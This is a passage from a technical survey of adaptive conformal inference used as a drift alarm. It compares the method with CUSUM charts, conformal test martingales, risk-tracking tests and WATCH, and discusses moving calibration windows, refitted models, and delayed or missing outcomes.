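In an appendix, Gibbs and Candès plot the adapted level for the four shares in their main experiment and for the election-night forecasts. They do not use these curves to look for drift. The curves support their choice of step size and allow a comparison with an alternative update that replaces the latest miss by a weighted average of past misses:

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma\Big(\alpha-\sum_{s=1}^{t}w_s\,\text{err}_s\Big),\qquad w_s\propto 0.95^{\,t-s}.$$

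Gibbs and Candès report almost identical results for the two rules, with smoother curves for the weighted one. The weights spread the effect of each miss over later outcomes, with an average lag of 19 outcomes, so the level runs slightly behind the count of excess misses, which is a small drawback for an alarm. Over the long term, the level can be read the same way under both rules.

A dip in the adapted level during the 2008 crisis doesn't establish that the level works as a drift alarm. The four stocks were selected for a visible failure, so we can't tell from them how often the level would dip without a crisis. Estimating that would require setting an alarm limit in advance, listing the real changes and counting the alarms that occur outside them.

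Nobody seems to have published such a test of the adapted level against standard drift detectors. Atarmla comes closest, but the detectors there monitor the miss rate of a threshold tracker on simulated data. Recent systems tend to add a separate detector instead. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) uses a sliding-window detector to trigger a weighted conformal method, and Liang and colleagues scan for coverage errors at a fixed threshold. The delays and false-alarm rates given here for the adapted level are therefore calculated for an idealised stream, and they could be worse on real data.

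### Comparison with a CUSUM chart

The cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart is a natural competitor. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) counts it among the classical methods of drift detection. It can run on the hits and misses of a frozen reference, here the original interval at its original width. The chart keeps a sum $S_t$ that starts at zero:

$$S_t=\max\big(0,\; S_{t-1}+\text{err}^{\text{frozen}}_t-k\big).$$

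Each miss adds one to the chart's running sum, and every outcome, including a miss, subtracts an allowance $k$. The sum cannot fall below zero, so a long period with few misses does not offset later ones. The chart signals an alarm when the sum reaches a limit $h$.

The allowance should lie between the normal miss rate and the rate the operator wants to detect. To distinguish a miss rate of 10% from one of 20.6%, likelihood-ratio theory gives an allowance of 0.148. An allowance of $1/7$, or about 0.143, is close and makes an exact calculation easy. With $h = 8.4$, the chart gives a false alarm about every 26,000 outcomes, almost the same rate as the level alarm at 0.055.

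The table compares the average delays after an abrupt, permanent increase in errors. The figures for the level alarm are approximate. They allow for random fluctuations, so they include a delay for the 10% increase even though the average path never crosses the limit.

| Growth in errors | Miss rate of the frozen interval | Where the level settles | Delay of the level alarm | Delay of the CUSUM chart |
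|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13.5% | 0.070 | about 750 | about 970 |
| 20% | 17.0% | 0.048 | about 230 | about 235 |
| 30% | 20.6% | 0.0325 | about 130 | about 120 |
| 100% | 41.1% | 0.001 | about 34 | about 32 |

The two alarms are surprisingly close. The frozen interval collects more misses, about 14 above target in the first 130 outcomes compared with nine for ACI, but subtracting the chart's allowance removes much of this advantage. The 10% row doesn't show that the level alarm is better at finding small changes, because this chart was designed for a larger one. With an allowance of $1/8$ and a higher limit to match, a CUSUM chart finds the 10% increase after about 710 outcomes, but its delay for the 30% increase rises to about 140.

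The CUSUM and the adapted level differ more after the first alarm. If errors grow by 30%, the CUSUM keeps rising by about six per hundred outcomes and exceeds 60 after 1,000, far beyond its limit. The level settles at 0.0325 and is below its alarm limit about 98% of the time, so an operator who checks it once a month will almost certainly see the problem. If errors grow by only 20%, the level is back above the limit about 30% of the time. At 10%, it is above the limit nearly 90% of the time, and an operator who checks only occasionally would probably find nothing wrong, so the first crossing needs to be recorded permanently.

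The second difference is that the CUSUM chart has its own allowance and limit, so the operator can tune it to the changes that matter. The level alarm has to use the step size chosen to restore coverage. A step size of 0.005 happens to be nearly the best for detecting a 30% growth in errors. An operator who raises it to 0.03 to restore coverage faster can no longer use the three-sigma alarm, but a chart on the frozen reference is unaffected.

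The level alarm only requires storing one number per prediction, and an operator can apply it to old logs that contain the level or the sequence of hits and misses. The frozen reference requires running the original model and calibration in parallel. Neither method, as set up here, guarantees a false-alarm rate when its assumptions fail. Tests like those in *WATCH* (2025), which build on conformal martingales, aim to provide that guarantee.

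## Drift that the adapted level does not show

The level alarm worked in the running example because all the calibration scores dated from before the change. If the scores or the model change along with the data, the adapted level can return to 0.10 while the predictions remain worse than before.

### Moving calibration windows

Many systems calibrate on a moving window, which adds each new score and drops the oldest. Gibbs and Candès did this in their share-price experiment. In the running example, 3.25% of the old scores and 10% of the new ones exceed the required half-width of 2.14. When new scores make up a fraction $f$ of the window, the ideal level is therefore

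$$\alpha^* = 0.0325 + 0.0675\,f.$$

The ideal level drops to 0.0325 at the change and climbs back to 0.10 as the window fills with new scores. The adapted level follows with a lag. With a window of 500 scores and a step size of 0.005, its average path falls to a minimum of about 0.060 after some 200 outcomes, which is still above the alarm limit of 0.055. With a window of 250, the minimum is about 0.071. With 1,250, it is about 0.049, so the average path crosses the limit but rises above it again after a few hundred outcomes. In all three cases the intervals stay 30% wider than before the change.

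The change also disappears from the coverage record. By the telescoping identity, total excess misses are zero when the level returns to its starting value. With fixed scores, the change permanently adds 13.5 excess misses to the total. With a window of 500, the total peaks at about eight and then falls to zero, because the intervals cover slightly more than 90% while the level recovers.

| Calibration scores | Ideal level after the errors grow by 30% | 90% quantile of the scores | What to watch |
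|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.0325 permanently | stays at 1.645 | the level |
| Moving window of 500 | back to 0.10 after 500 outcomes | 2.14 after 500 outcomes | the quantile |
| Growing window that starts with 500 | 0.066 after 500 outcomes, 0.093 after 4,500 | 1.90 after 500 outcomes, 2.10 after 4,500 | the quantile of the latest scores alone |

The quantile shows the drift clearly if someone monitors it. On stable data, the 90% quantile of 500 scores has a standard deviation of about 0.065, so a rise of 0.5 is more than seven standard deviations. But the operator has to compare the quantile with its value at approval, because last month's value may already include the drift.

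*OmniST* (Vashishtha, 2026) combines a moving window with ACI in forecasts for sensor networks. The window's quantile sets a base half-width, and ACI multiplies it by a correction. On drifting data, a fixed interval covered 76% of outcomes overall and 50% late in the test period. The combination raised coverage to 89% overall and 96% late in the period, with wider intervals. The ACI correction measures only the drift that the window has not yet absorbed.

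Simulations by El Halabi and Brandt, in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, show that the effect of drift on interval width depends on the type of change. They used a window of 250 signed errors, so the interval did not have to be centred on the forecast. When the standard deviation of the errors rose, the intervals widened and stayed wide until it fell again. When the mean of the errors shifted, the width jumped and then shrank back as the interval moved to the new mean. After that, as with AdaptNC, only the interval's distance from the forecast shows the bias.

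### Refitted models and normalised scores

Gibbs and Candès recommend refitting the model at every step on the most recent data, because the length of the intervals depends on how well the model predicts. Refitting helps prediction but makes the adapted level less useful for detecting drift. If the refitted model learns the new relation quickly, the errors hardly grow and the level hardly changes, so the operator has a working model but no record that the old one failed.

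Refitting can also hide a permanent loss of accuracy. Suppose the outcomes have a standard deviation of 1.3, and a sensor reading lets the model explain 41% of their variance, which leaves errors with a standard deviation of 1. Then the sensor breaks and returns only noise. The refitted model learns to ignore it and always predicts the average, so its errors have a standard deviation of 1.3. Once the window contains only these errors, the level returns to 0.10, although the model no longer explains any of the variance. A frozen copy that still uses the sensor would have errors with a standard deviation of 1.54, which makes the fault easier to find.

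The choice of score matters for the same reason. Gibbs and Candès point out that the ideal level corresponds one-to-one to the $1-\alpha$ quantile of the score, so it moves only when that quantile moves relative to the calibration scores. They used this to explain why ACI covered share-price volatility much better with errors divided by the forecast than with raw errors. Dividing by the forecast improves coverage, but it also makes changes in the market harder to detect from the adapted level.

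Suppose a volatility forecast is correct and daily returns are normal, so the 90% quantile of the normalised score is 1.71. If the variance of the returns doubles and the forecast doubles with it, the normalised scores keep the same distribution. The level therefore stays at 0.10, while the interval doubles in length. If the calibration scores were instead raw errors from the calm period, the old half-width would miss 47% of outcomes, and the level would have to fall to 0.036 to restore 90% coverage.

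In this case the steady level is arguably correct, since the model predicted the rise in volatility and did not get worse. A steady level is misleading when the divisor comes from the model's own recent errors. If these errors grow by 30%, the divisor soon grows by 30% too, and the ratio returns to its old distribution. An operator who uses such a score should log the divisor or the raw errors.

### Changes that leave the miss rate alone

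ACI adjusts its level using only whether each outcome falls inside the set, so a model can lose accuracy without changing the level. For example, a classifier's sets might include every label with a probability of at least 0.15. For a typical image, it gives the true class 0.60, one wrong class 0.20 and all others less than 0.15. After drift, it gives a wrong class 0.50 and the true class 0.30 on one in five of the images it used to classify correctly. The sets for these images still contain two labels, including the true one. If accuracy was 80% before the drift, it falls to 64%, while coverage, set size and level do not change.

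Opposite changes in two groups can also cancel. Suppose a minority makes up 10% of cases and its errors double, so that the interval of ±1.645 misses 41% of its outcomes. An 11% reduction in the majority's errors lowers the majority's miss rate to 6.5%, which is enough to keep the overall miss rate at 10%. Neither the level nor the pooled quantile then moves. Separate miss counts for each group would show the problem, but the minority's count grows slowly because the group supplies only one outcome in ten.

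A drop in noise can hide a rise in model error in the same way. If the variance of the unpredictable part of the outcomes drops from 1 to 0.5 while a fault in the model adds 0.5, the total is still 1. The operator sees steady errors, although a sound model's errors would have shrunk.

A bad month can also offset a good one in the average miss rate. El Halabi and Brandt therefore report both that average and the largest gap between the miss rate and its target over any 100 or 250 consecutive outcomes.

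### When the level falls and the model is no worse

The opposite mistake is to blame the model for a change in the noise. Weather can be harder to predict in one season than in another. If the standard deviation of the unpredictable part of the outcomes grows from 1 to 1.3, even the best possible forecaster's errors grow by 30%, and the level settles at 0.0325, just as it would after a real decline in the model. The wider intervals are correct, and retraining would not help.

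A simple benchmark, such as a forecast that repeats yesterday's value or last year's average, helps tell these cases apart. If the benchmark's errors grow about as much as the model's, extra noise is the likelier cause. If only the model's errors grow, the operator has reason to suspect the model. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the same change can hurt both forecasts for different reasons.

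The level can also fall when the error distribution has not changed. In some simulations, El Halabi and Brandt set each error to 0.99 times the previous one plus a small random term, keeping the overall variance at 1. Large errors then arrive in long runs, and each run lowers the level. Alarm limits calculated for independent errors would produce many false alarms on such a stream.

### Late outcomes

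A forecast for 30 days ahead has to wait 30 days for its outcome. El Halabi and Brandt study ACI with a fixed delay of $\tau$ steps, where the update becomes

$$\alpha_{t+\tau} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{err}_t).$$

With $\tau = 5$, the level at time 6 depends on the outcome at time 1 and not on those at times 2 to 5. Times 1, 6, 11 and 16 form one sequence, times 2, 7, 12 and 17 the next, and so on. The delayed method is therefore five ordinary copies of ACI that take turns. Each copy obeys the usual proof. If all of them start at the same level $\alpha_1$, the miss rate $\bar e_T$ over the first $T$ outcomes satisfies

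$$|\bar e_T-\alpha| \le \frac{\tau}{T}\left(1+\frac{\max(\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1)}{\gamma}\right),$$

which is $\tau$ times the bound for ordinary ACI. With the usual settings, the right-hand side is $181\,\tau/T$. For a delay of 30 steps, it allows a deviation of 54 percentage points after 10,000 outcomes. Each copy can run at most 21 misses over target, so excess misses alone cannot exceed 630, or 6.3 points.

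The delay also slows the alarm by much more than 30 steps, because each of the 30 levels moves only once every 30 outcomes. With fixed calibration scores and errors that grow by 30%, a single level needs about 3,900 outcomes to reach the limit of 0.055, compared with 130 without delay. The average of all 30 levels is a better signal. If the errors are independent, its standard deviation is only 0.0027, and it crosses its own three-sigma limit after roughly 500 outcomes. Coverage is more informative here than in ordinary ACI, because the slow repair produces about 405 excess misses instead of 13.5.

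A delay matters less if conditions persist. El Halabi and Brandt express this with the delay-to-memory ratio $r = \tau/L$, where $\tau$ is the delay and $L$, the memory, is the number of steps in which the relevant signal's autocorrelation falls to $1/e$, about 0.37. In an AR(1) process, where each error is $\varphi$ times the last plus noise, $L = -1/\ln\varphi$. For $\varphi = 0.95$, the memory is 19.5 steps, and the correlation is 0.77 after a delay of 5 steps and 0.13 after 40.

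They tested the ratio $r$ on simulated errors, with delays from 1 to 40 steps and 7,000 steps per run. For each setting, they chose a step size with close to the best Winkler score, preferring those with at least 89% coverage. They plotted the scores against the raw delay and against $r$. If the ratio explains the effect of delay, the curves for processes with different memories should lie closer together when plotted against $r$.

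| Simulated errors | What persists | Reduction in scatter when $r$ replaces the delay |
|---|---|---|
| AR(1) | the error itself | 79% |
| GARCH(1,1) | the size of the error | 46% |
| Two alternating regimes, different means | the regime | 9% |
| Two alternating regimes, different variances | the regime | 27% |
| Two alternating regimes, both different | the regime | 10% |

For AR(1) errors, the results change near $r = 1$. At shorter delays, ACI can use the correlation and usually scores better than on independent errors. The best score is 2.3, with $\varphi = 0.99$ and a delay of one step, compared with 4.15 for independent errors, but coverage in that region is only 83% to 86%. Above $r = 1$, the advantage disappears and small step sizes do best. With independent errors, the delay makes no difference.

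The ratio $r$ works better for deciding whether to normalise. Dividing by the current scale of the errors generally helps while the delay is short relative to the memory of the volatility. It starts to do harm near $r = 1$, because the scale will have changed by the time the outcome occurs. Here, using $r$ reduces the scatter by 50% for GARCH errors and by more than 80% for the regimes with changing variance.

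These findings come from simulations in which the memory is known and the step size is chosen with hindsight. An operator has neither advantage, so the practical lesson for monitoring is narrower. After a permanent change, late outcomes still describe current conditions, so the delay only slows the response. When regimes are short-lived, the level may respond to conditions that have already ended. For two equally common and equally persistent regimes, the regime at the target time differs from the one at the time of the forecast with probability $\tfrac12(1-e^{-r})$, which is 32% at $r = 1$.

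El Halabi and Brandt also simulated abrupt shifts and timed how long coverage over the last 100 outcomes stayed below 89%. Longer delays made the dips deeper, though not always longer. When the mean of the errors jumped by 4, the dip lasted 131 steps with a delay of 5 and 114 steps with a delay of 40, perhaps because the step size chosen for the longer delay was larger. For the smallest shift, the dips lasted from 1 to 139 steps without a clear pattern, since coverage over 100 outcomes often crosses 89% by chance.

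### Missing outcomes

Some outcomes never arrive. Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, adapt online conformal methods to this case. If the outcome at time $t$ arrives with a known probability $p_t$, their version of ACI divides the step by that probability:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \frac{\gamma}{p_t}(\alpha-\text{err}_t)\,\text{obs}_t,$$

where $\text{obs}_t$ is 1 if the outcome arrives and 0 otherwise. Without an outcome the level stays put. *Online Conformal Probabilistic Numerics via Adaptive Edge-Cloud Offloading* (2025) traces this weighting to the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, a standard tool for missing data in statistics.

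The larger steps keep the average adjustment the same but add noise. If one outcome in ten arrives, a miss lowers the level by 4.5 points instead of 0.45, and the level's standard deviation rises from 0.015 to 0.047. A three-sigma limit would be below zero, so the level is useless as an alarm. An operator can avoid the noise by leaving the step at 0.005, but the average path then takes about 1,300 predictions to reach the limit.

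Zhao and colleagues compared both kinds of step on Amazon's share price with 10% of outcomes visible. At the largest learning rate, both had similar coverage, but dividing by the probability produced much longer intervals. At the smallest learning rate, dividing by the probability improved coverage. They also built a robot that asks a person for help when its prediction intervals are wide. The robot asked more often after the person switched from wiping a surface in a straight line to wiping it in a zigzag. In a system like this, a rise in requests is a sign of drift.

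In *Mirror Online Conformal Prediction with Intermittent Feedback*, Wang, Zecchin and Simeone (2025) bound the expected long-run coverage error, and the bound loosens as the smallest feedback probability falls. They tested the method on 2,400 indoor positions in three buildings, where outcomes arrived with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The miss rate converged to the 10% target, but they plot one rate for all three buildings, so too many misses in one building could be offset by too few in another.

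The weighting fails if the chance of seeing an outcome depends on the outcome in an unknown way. Suppose hits always reach the log but only half of the misses do. If ACI then holds the logged miss rate at 10%, the true rate is 18%. With clinical models, treatment can also change the outcomes themselves. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026) deals with a related problem in testing AI agents on a limited computing budget. A run that the tester stops early has no final result, so it can hide a coverage error.

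*Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) studies a setting in which the true label is visible only if it lies inside the prediction set. The level can still adapt, because a label that stays hidden must lie outside the set. But a moving window of scores would never receive the largest ones, so its quantile would be too small and would shrink further each time the window refilled.

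*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that either issues a prediction set or asks for the true label at each step, so it gets no feedback on whether the sets it issues are right. Over $T$ steps, it asks for labels at a randomly chosen share $T^{-1/3}$ of them, which is 4.6% when $T$ is 10,000. With 32 candidate thresholds and 10,000 steps, the proof guarantees only that expected coverage is no more than 22 percentage points below the chosen parameter, though it counts every request for a label as a miss.

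Skalse and colleagues tested the new method on a classifier that sorts language model prompts into 14 safety categories. The classifier's accuracy was 78.5% on ordinary prompts and 59.1% on prompts rewritten to evade detection. ACI produced smaller prediction sets at similar coverage, but the gap was modest given that ACI used every label and the new method used only about 5% of them.

Labeling random requests also checks the model directly. In the test with 6,404 rewritten prompts, about 350 labels would be enough to estimate accuracy with a standard error of 2.6 points, so the 19-point drop would be obvious. This check doesn't depend on the level, the window or the size of the prediction sets.

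Without any labels, neither the repair nor this check is possible. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves that no rule without labels can find the correct score quantile for every class if inputs and outcomes may change together in any way. The proof changes these quantiles while leaving everything visible without labels the same. ACI does not adjust its level until an outcome arrives. If the data feed breaks, the level keeps its last value, and the log shows the same flat line as it would for a model that is working well. An operator therefore has to record how many outcomes came in and how old the latest one is.

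## Separate tests that run beside the adaptive method

ACI adjusts its prediction sets to bring their miss rate back to the target, so a test of whether those sets still cover 90% of outcomes soon stops gaining evidence. Such a test can be framed as a bet, in which a gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that more than one outcome in ten will miss. With a stake of $\lambda$, each miss multiplies the wealth by $1+0.9\lambda$ and each hit multiplies it by $1-0.1\lambda$. If the probability of a miss is 10%, the bet is fair and the gambler gains nothing on average. If misses are more frequent, the wealth tends to grow, so a large wealth is evidence of drift.

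The table applies this bet to the running example, in which the errors grow by 30%. It uses the average number of misses and, generously, the best fixed stake in hindsight.

| Outcomes since the change | Wealth from betting on ACI's misses | Wealth from betting on the frozen interval's misses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15 | 140 |
| 500 | 6 | 5 × 10¹⁰ |
| 1,000 | 2.7 | 2 × 10²¹ |
| 10,000 | 1.1 | more than 10²⁰⁰ |

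ACI's excess misses soon stop, and the hits that follow weaken the evidence. With the usual settings, the excess cannot exceed 21. A gambler with a fixed stake who has not reached a wealth of 20 within about the first 760 outcomes therefore never will, however bad the model becomes.

A useful test must use a quantity that the adaptive method does not change, such as the errors of the frozen reference ranked against its original calibration scores.

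### Conformal test martingales

Hits and misses ignore how large an error was. Vovk and colleagues introduced a finer test in 2003, the conformal test martingale, which bets on conformal p-values. For a new score $s$ and $n$ reference scores $s_i$, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{\#\{i : s_i > s\} + u\,(1+\#\{i : s_i = s\})}{n+1},$$

where $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. With absolute errors as scores, $p$ is roughly the share of reference errors larger than the new one. It is almost the same number as $\beta_t$ in the pinball loss. ACI moves $\alpha_t$ in response to these values but does not change them, as long as the model and the calibration scores stay fixed.

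If the data are exchangeable and each new score joins the reference set after its turn, the p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. When the model's errors grow, small p-values become more common. The gambler chooses a betting function before each outcome, and its average over uniform p-values has to be 1, so that the bet is fair. *WATCH* uses

$$h(p) = 1 + \varepsilon\,(p - 0.5), \qquad \varepsilon \in \{-1, 0, 1\}.$$

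Setting $\varepsilon=-1$ is a bet on small p-values, and 0 means not betting. Here are five outcomes from the running example with $\varepsilon=-1$, so that each p-value multiplies the wealth by $1.5-p$:

| Absolute error | p-value | Multiplier | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.64 | 0.10 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| 0.84 | 0.40 | 1.10 | 1.54 |
| 1.96 | 0.05 | 1.45 | 2.23 |
| 0.39 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 1.79 |
| 1.28 | 0.20 | 1.30 | 2.32 |

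A martingale is a process whose expected next value equals its present value, like wealth in a fair game. Ville's inequality limits how often such wealth gets large by luck. For a martingale $M_t$ that starts at 1 and never goes below zero,

$$P(M_t \ge c \text{ at any time } t) \le \frac{1}{c}.$$

To see why, suppose the gambler stops as soon as the wealth reaches 20. The game is fair, so the average wealth cannot exceed the initial 1, as it would if the chance of reaching 20 were above 1/20. An operator who sounds the alarm at a wealth of 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, even after checking every outcome for years. Ordinary significance tests lack this guarantee. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) recomputed an ordinary 90% confidence bound as data came in, and the bound's cumulative error rate soon exceeded 10% (*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting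 harmful distribution shifts*).

With 30% larger errors, the average p-value falls from 0.5 to 0.417. Wealth from the bet with $\varepsilon=-1$ then typically grows about 3.5% per outcome and reaches 20 after about 90 outcomes. A gambler who knew the new distribution of the p-values could use its density as the betting function and would need only about 36 outcomes. *Online monotone density estimation and log-optimal calibration* (Hore, Wang and Ramdas, 2026) shows how to learn such a density from past p-values, provided that small p-values are at least as likely as large ones. Under bounds on the density, the expected loss in log-wealth from having to learn it grows only like the cube root of the number of outcomes.

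### Drift that comes late

These delays assume that the gambler starts betting on the day of the change. Without drift, the bet with $\varepsilon=-1$ typically loses about 4.4% of the wealth per outcome. After 1,000 stable outcomes the wealth is around $e^{-45}$, so the gambler needs roughly 1,400 outcomes after the change to reach 20.

*Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) avoids most of this loss by splitting the initial wealth among gamblers, one for each possible starting time. Each gambler holds its share as cash until its starting time, then learns how to bet from new data alone. The shares add up to 1, so the total wealth still satisfies Ville's inequality. A gambler who starts after 1,000 outcomes receives a share of about $e^{-11}$, far more than $e^{-45}$. If its wealth then grows at the rate of the simple bet, the delay falls from 1,400 outcomes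 to about 420.

In their simulations, a test that learned a single bet online had a median detection delay of 24 outcomes when the shift came at the start and 216 when it came after 4,000 stable outcomes. The restarting method's delay grew by only two to four outcomes each time the stable period became 2.7 times as long.

A test whose probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most $\alpha$ must become stricter over time. Liu and colleagues prove that its detection delay for a change around time $t$ must grow at least like $\ln(t/\alpha)$ divided by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new distribution lies from the old. A CUSUM chart's delay need not grow this way because the chart controls only the average time between false alarms, and it will eventually raise one.

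### Which scores to compare with

Adding each new score to the reference set makes the p-values independent, but it brings back the problem with moving calibration windows. In the running example, adding 500 new scores to the 500 old ones raises the average p-value from 0.417 to 0.459, so the evidence accumulates more slowly.

A fixed reference set avoids the contamination but makes the p-values dependent. If the calibration errors are unusually small by chance, every later error looks slightly too large, and the wealth can grow without any drift. In 2026, Shaer and colleagues proposed correcting for this by subtracting a penalty from each bet's return to account for uncertainty about the reference distribution. With a standard 95% confidence band, the penalty per unit staked corresponds to a shift in the average p-value of 0.061 for 500 calibration scores and 0.086 for 250. The 30% growth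 in errors moves the average by 0.083, so no fixed bet of this kind is profitable with 250 scores.

Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, replace the tax with an exact calculation. The $n$ sorted calibration scores divide the line into $n+1$ gaps. If nothing has changed, the probability that the score at time $t$ falls into gap $j$, given where the earlier ones fell, is

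$$\frac{1+N_j}{n+t},$$

where $N_j$ is the number of new scores already in that gap. With nine calibration scores there are ten gaps, and the first new score falls into the top one with probability 1/10. If it does, the second falls there with probability 2/11, because a gap that has already caught a score is probably a wide one. A gambler who bets against these probabilities plays a fair game despite the dependence.

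The gain is largest when calibration data are scarce. Kuang and Xia monitored an image classifier on corrupted pictures. With 30 calibration images, their test reached an 80% detection probability after 23 pictures, while the taxed test needed 3,757. With 50 calibration images, their test needed 20 pictures and the taxed test needed 94.

They also show that a bet on whether scores have risen or fallen misses symmetric changes. When they increased the standard deviation of a normal distribution from 1 to 1.5, such bets almost never detected the change within 1,000 observations, while a bet on distance from the centre nearly always did. An operator who monitors signed forecast errors would have this problem, but absolute errors avoid it here because a wider spread makes them larger.

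A small calibration sample also limits what any test can achieve. An endless stream eventually reveals the new distribution exactly, but only the $n$ calibration scores give information about the old one. Kuang and Xia prove that if a test keeps its false-alarm probability at $\alpha$ for every possible distribution, its chance of ever detecting a change is no higher than the power of the best level-$\alpha$ test for determining, from the calibration scores alone, whether they came from the old distribution or the new one. If the errors are normal and the change makes them 30% larger, this limit at $\alpha = 0.05$ is about 43% with 20 calibration scores, 81% with 50 and 98% with 100.

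A test would be useless if it had to keep its false-alarm probability at 5% for every distribution and each particular calibration sample, not just on average over samples. Kuang and Xia prove that such a test would detect any change with a probability of at most 5%, because any given sample could, however improbably, have come from almost the same distribution as the new data. Shaer and colleagues avoid this limit by allowing their guarantee to fail for a small share of calibration samples.

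### Tracking the loss directly

A martingale on p-values responds to any change in the scores, including harmless ones and improvements if the gambler also bets on large p-values. Podkopaev and Ramdas instead test whether the model's risk, meaning its expected loss, has risen by more than a tolerance $\varepsilon_{\text{tol}}$. The loss can be any bounded quantity, such as classification error or miscoverage. Their method has three steps:

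1. It computes an upper confidence bound $U$ on the original risk from labelled data held out before deployment.
2. After each new outcome, it updates a lower bound $L_t$ on the average risk since deployment. These bounds form a confidence sequence, which holds at all times simultaneously with a chosen probability.
3. It raises an alarm when $L_t > U + \varepsilon_{\text{tol}}$.

If each bound fails with probability at most 2.5%, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. The guarantee also holds while the data keep drifting.

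Suppose the loss is the miss rate of the frozen interval, the tolerance is five percentage points, and uncertainty about the original risk adds another 2.5 points. The alarm threshold is then 17.5%. Errors that grow by 30% raise the miss rate to 20.6% and can trigger an alarm, but errors that grow by 20% raise it only to 17.0% and should not trigger one.

Because $L_t$ concerns the average since deployment, a long good period also offsets later harm. After 1,000 outcomes at a 10% miss rate, it takes about 2,400 more at 20.6% to lift the average above 17.5%. Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore describe a variant that starts a new test at every step and signals when any of the tests does. If each test has a false-alarm probability of $\delta$, this variant guarantees only that the average time to a false alarm is at least $1/\delta$. Guaranteeing an average of 20,000 steps requires $\delta = 0.00005$.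 *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) analyzes another detector of harmful shifts, whose expected delay is inversely related to the size of the rise in risk.

Podkopaev and Ramdas also tested the method on prediction sets for small photographs with artificial fog. They set a miscoverage target of 10% and counted a five-point drop in coverage as harmful. Only the densest of three levels of fog was consistently harmful. Lowering the target to 5% enlarged the sets and made the same fog less harmful to coverage, although the classifier was no better at recognising foggy pictures. A test that tracks miscoverage can therefore miss a decline in the classifier if the sets were large to begin with. Tracking set size or classification error as well would help detect it.

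### WATCH: adapting to some shifts and reporting others

*WATCH*, by Prinster, Han, Liu and Saria, presents a system of the same name that corrects for mild drift in the inputs and raises an alarm for other drift. Its example is a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from a patient's age. The system doesn't need to raise an alarm if there are a few more young adults, because their risk is low and easy to predict. Alarms are needed if the population is much older than in the training data, or if a new microbe appears that is especially severe in children.

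The system runs two martingales. One monitors only the inputs, by measuring how far each new input lies from its nearest neighbours. The other starts as an ordinary conformal test martingale on the prediction errors. When the wealth of the input monitor passes a preset threshold, a classifier begins learning to distinguish old inputs from new ones. Its output gives an estimate of how much more common each kind of input has become, and WATCH uses this estimate as a weight. If patients over 70 are now three times as common, each of their calibration scores counts three times as much. The weighted p-value is

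$$p^{w} = \sum_i w_i\big[\mathbf{1}\{s_i > s\} + u\,\mathbf{1}\{s_i = s\}\big],$$

where the weights $w_i$ add up to 1 and the sum includes the new case. The same weights resize the prediction sets.

If the relation between input and outcome has not changed and the weights are right, the weighted p-values are uniform and the second martingale should stay low. The two martingales together suggest a cause:

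| Input monitor | Weighted martingale | WATCH's diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| alarm | quiet | input shift that the weights can absorb |
| alarm | alarm | input shift too severe to absorb |
| quiet | alarm | changed relation between input and outcome |

According to the theorem as originally published, weighted p-values are always independent when the weights are right, but a counterexample with three observations disproves this. The corrected version adds a condition that each new case may depend on the set of earlier cases but not on their order. Prinster and colleagues note that the input shifts WATCH is meant to absorb satisfy this condition. However, WATCH keeps its calibration set fixed once the weighting begins, which creates the dependence that Kuang and Xia describe, so the false-alarm bound may hold only approximately in practice.

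For the first test, Prinster and colleagues used American medical survey data and shifted the mix of people after 500 of 3,000 cases. Coverage stayed at or above 90%. The ordinary martingale raised an unnecessary alarm, but the weighted one did not, and the intervals narrowed. They then corrupted the brightness of small photographs. With the mildest corruption and more than half the pictures clean, only the ordinary martingale raised an alarm. With the most severe corruption and 30% of the pictures clean, both martingales raised alarms.

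They measured how long each method took to detect harmful changes in the relation between input and outcome, using the medical, bicycle rental and superconductor data. They compared WATCH with ordinary conformal martingales and the two methods of Podkopaev and Ramdas, applied to miscoverage with zero tolerance. The table gives average delays over 200 runs with weighted prediction sets. The first two columns are for tests with at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, and the others are for tests that aim for an average of 20,000 steps before a false alarm. For the second kind of test, WATCH uses the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, which adds up the wealth of a series of gamblers, with a new one starting at each step.

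| Data | WATCH | Risk test | WATCH with Shiryaev–Roberts | Risk test restarted at every outcome | Risk test restarted every 50 outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 | 197 |
| Bicycle rentals | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 | 241 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 | 289 |

Under the stricter guarantee, WATCH raises an alarm three to nearly five times as fast as the risk test, partly because p-values, unlike miscoverage, reflect the size of each error. Under the looser guarantee, WATCH is clearly faster than the test restarted at every outcome only on the superconductor data, although that test takes much more computing time. Ordinary martingales were as fast as WATCH throughout, so the benefit of its weights is fewer unnecessary alarms and a possible diagnosis.

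### Choosing which changes to tolerate

Podkopaev and Ramdas ask the operator to state a tolerable loss as a number. WATCH tolerates any change in the inputs that its weights can correct, whatever the loss. This spares the operator from picking a tolerance, but a shift can be easy to correct and still make the predictions much less useful.

Suppose a model's errors have a standard deviation of 1 for easy cases and 2 for hard ones, and the share of hard cases rises from 10% to 50%. With correct weights, the p-values stay uniform and the intervals still cover 90% of outcomes, but the half-width grows by 44%, from 1.81 to 2.61. WATCH would class this as a shift it can absorb. Its weights restore coverage by widening the intervals, as ACI does by lowering its level, so the operator also has to watch the input monitor and the interval width.

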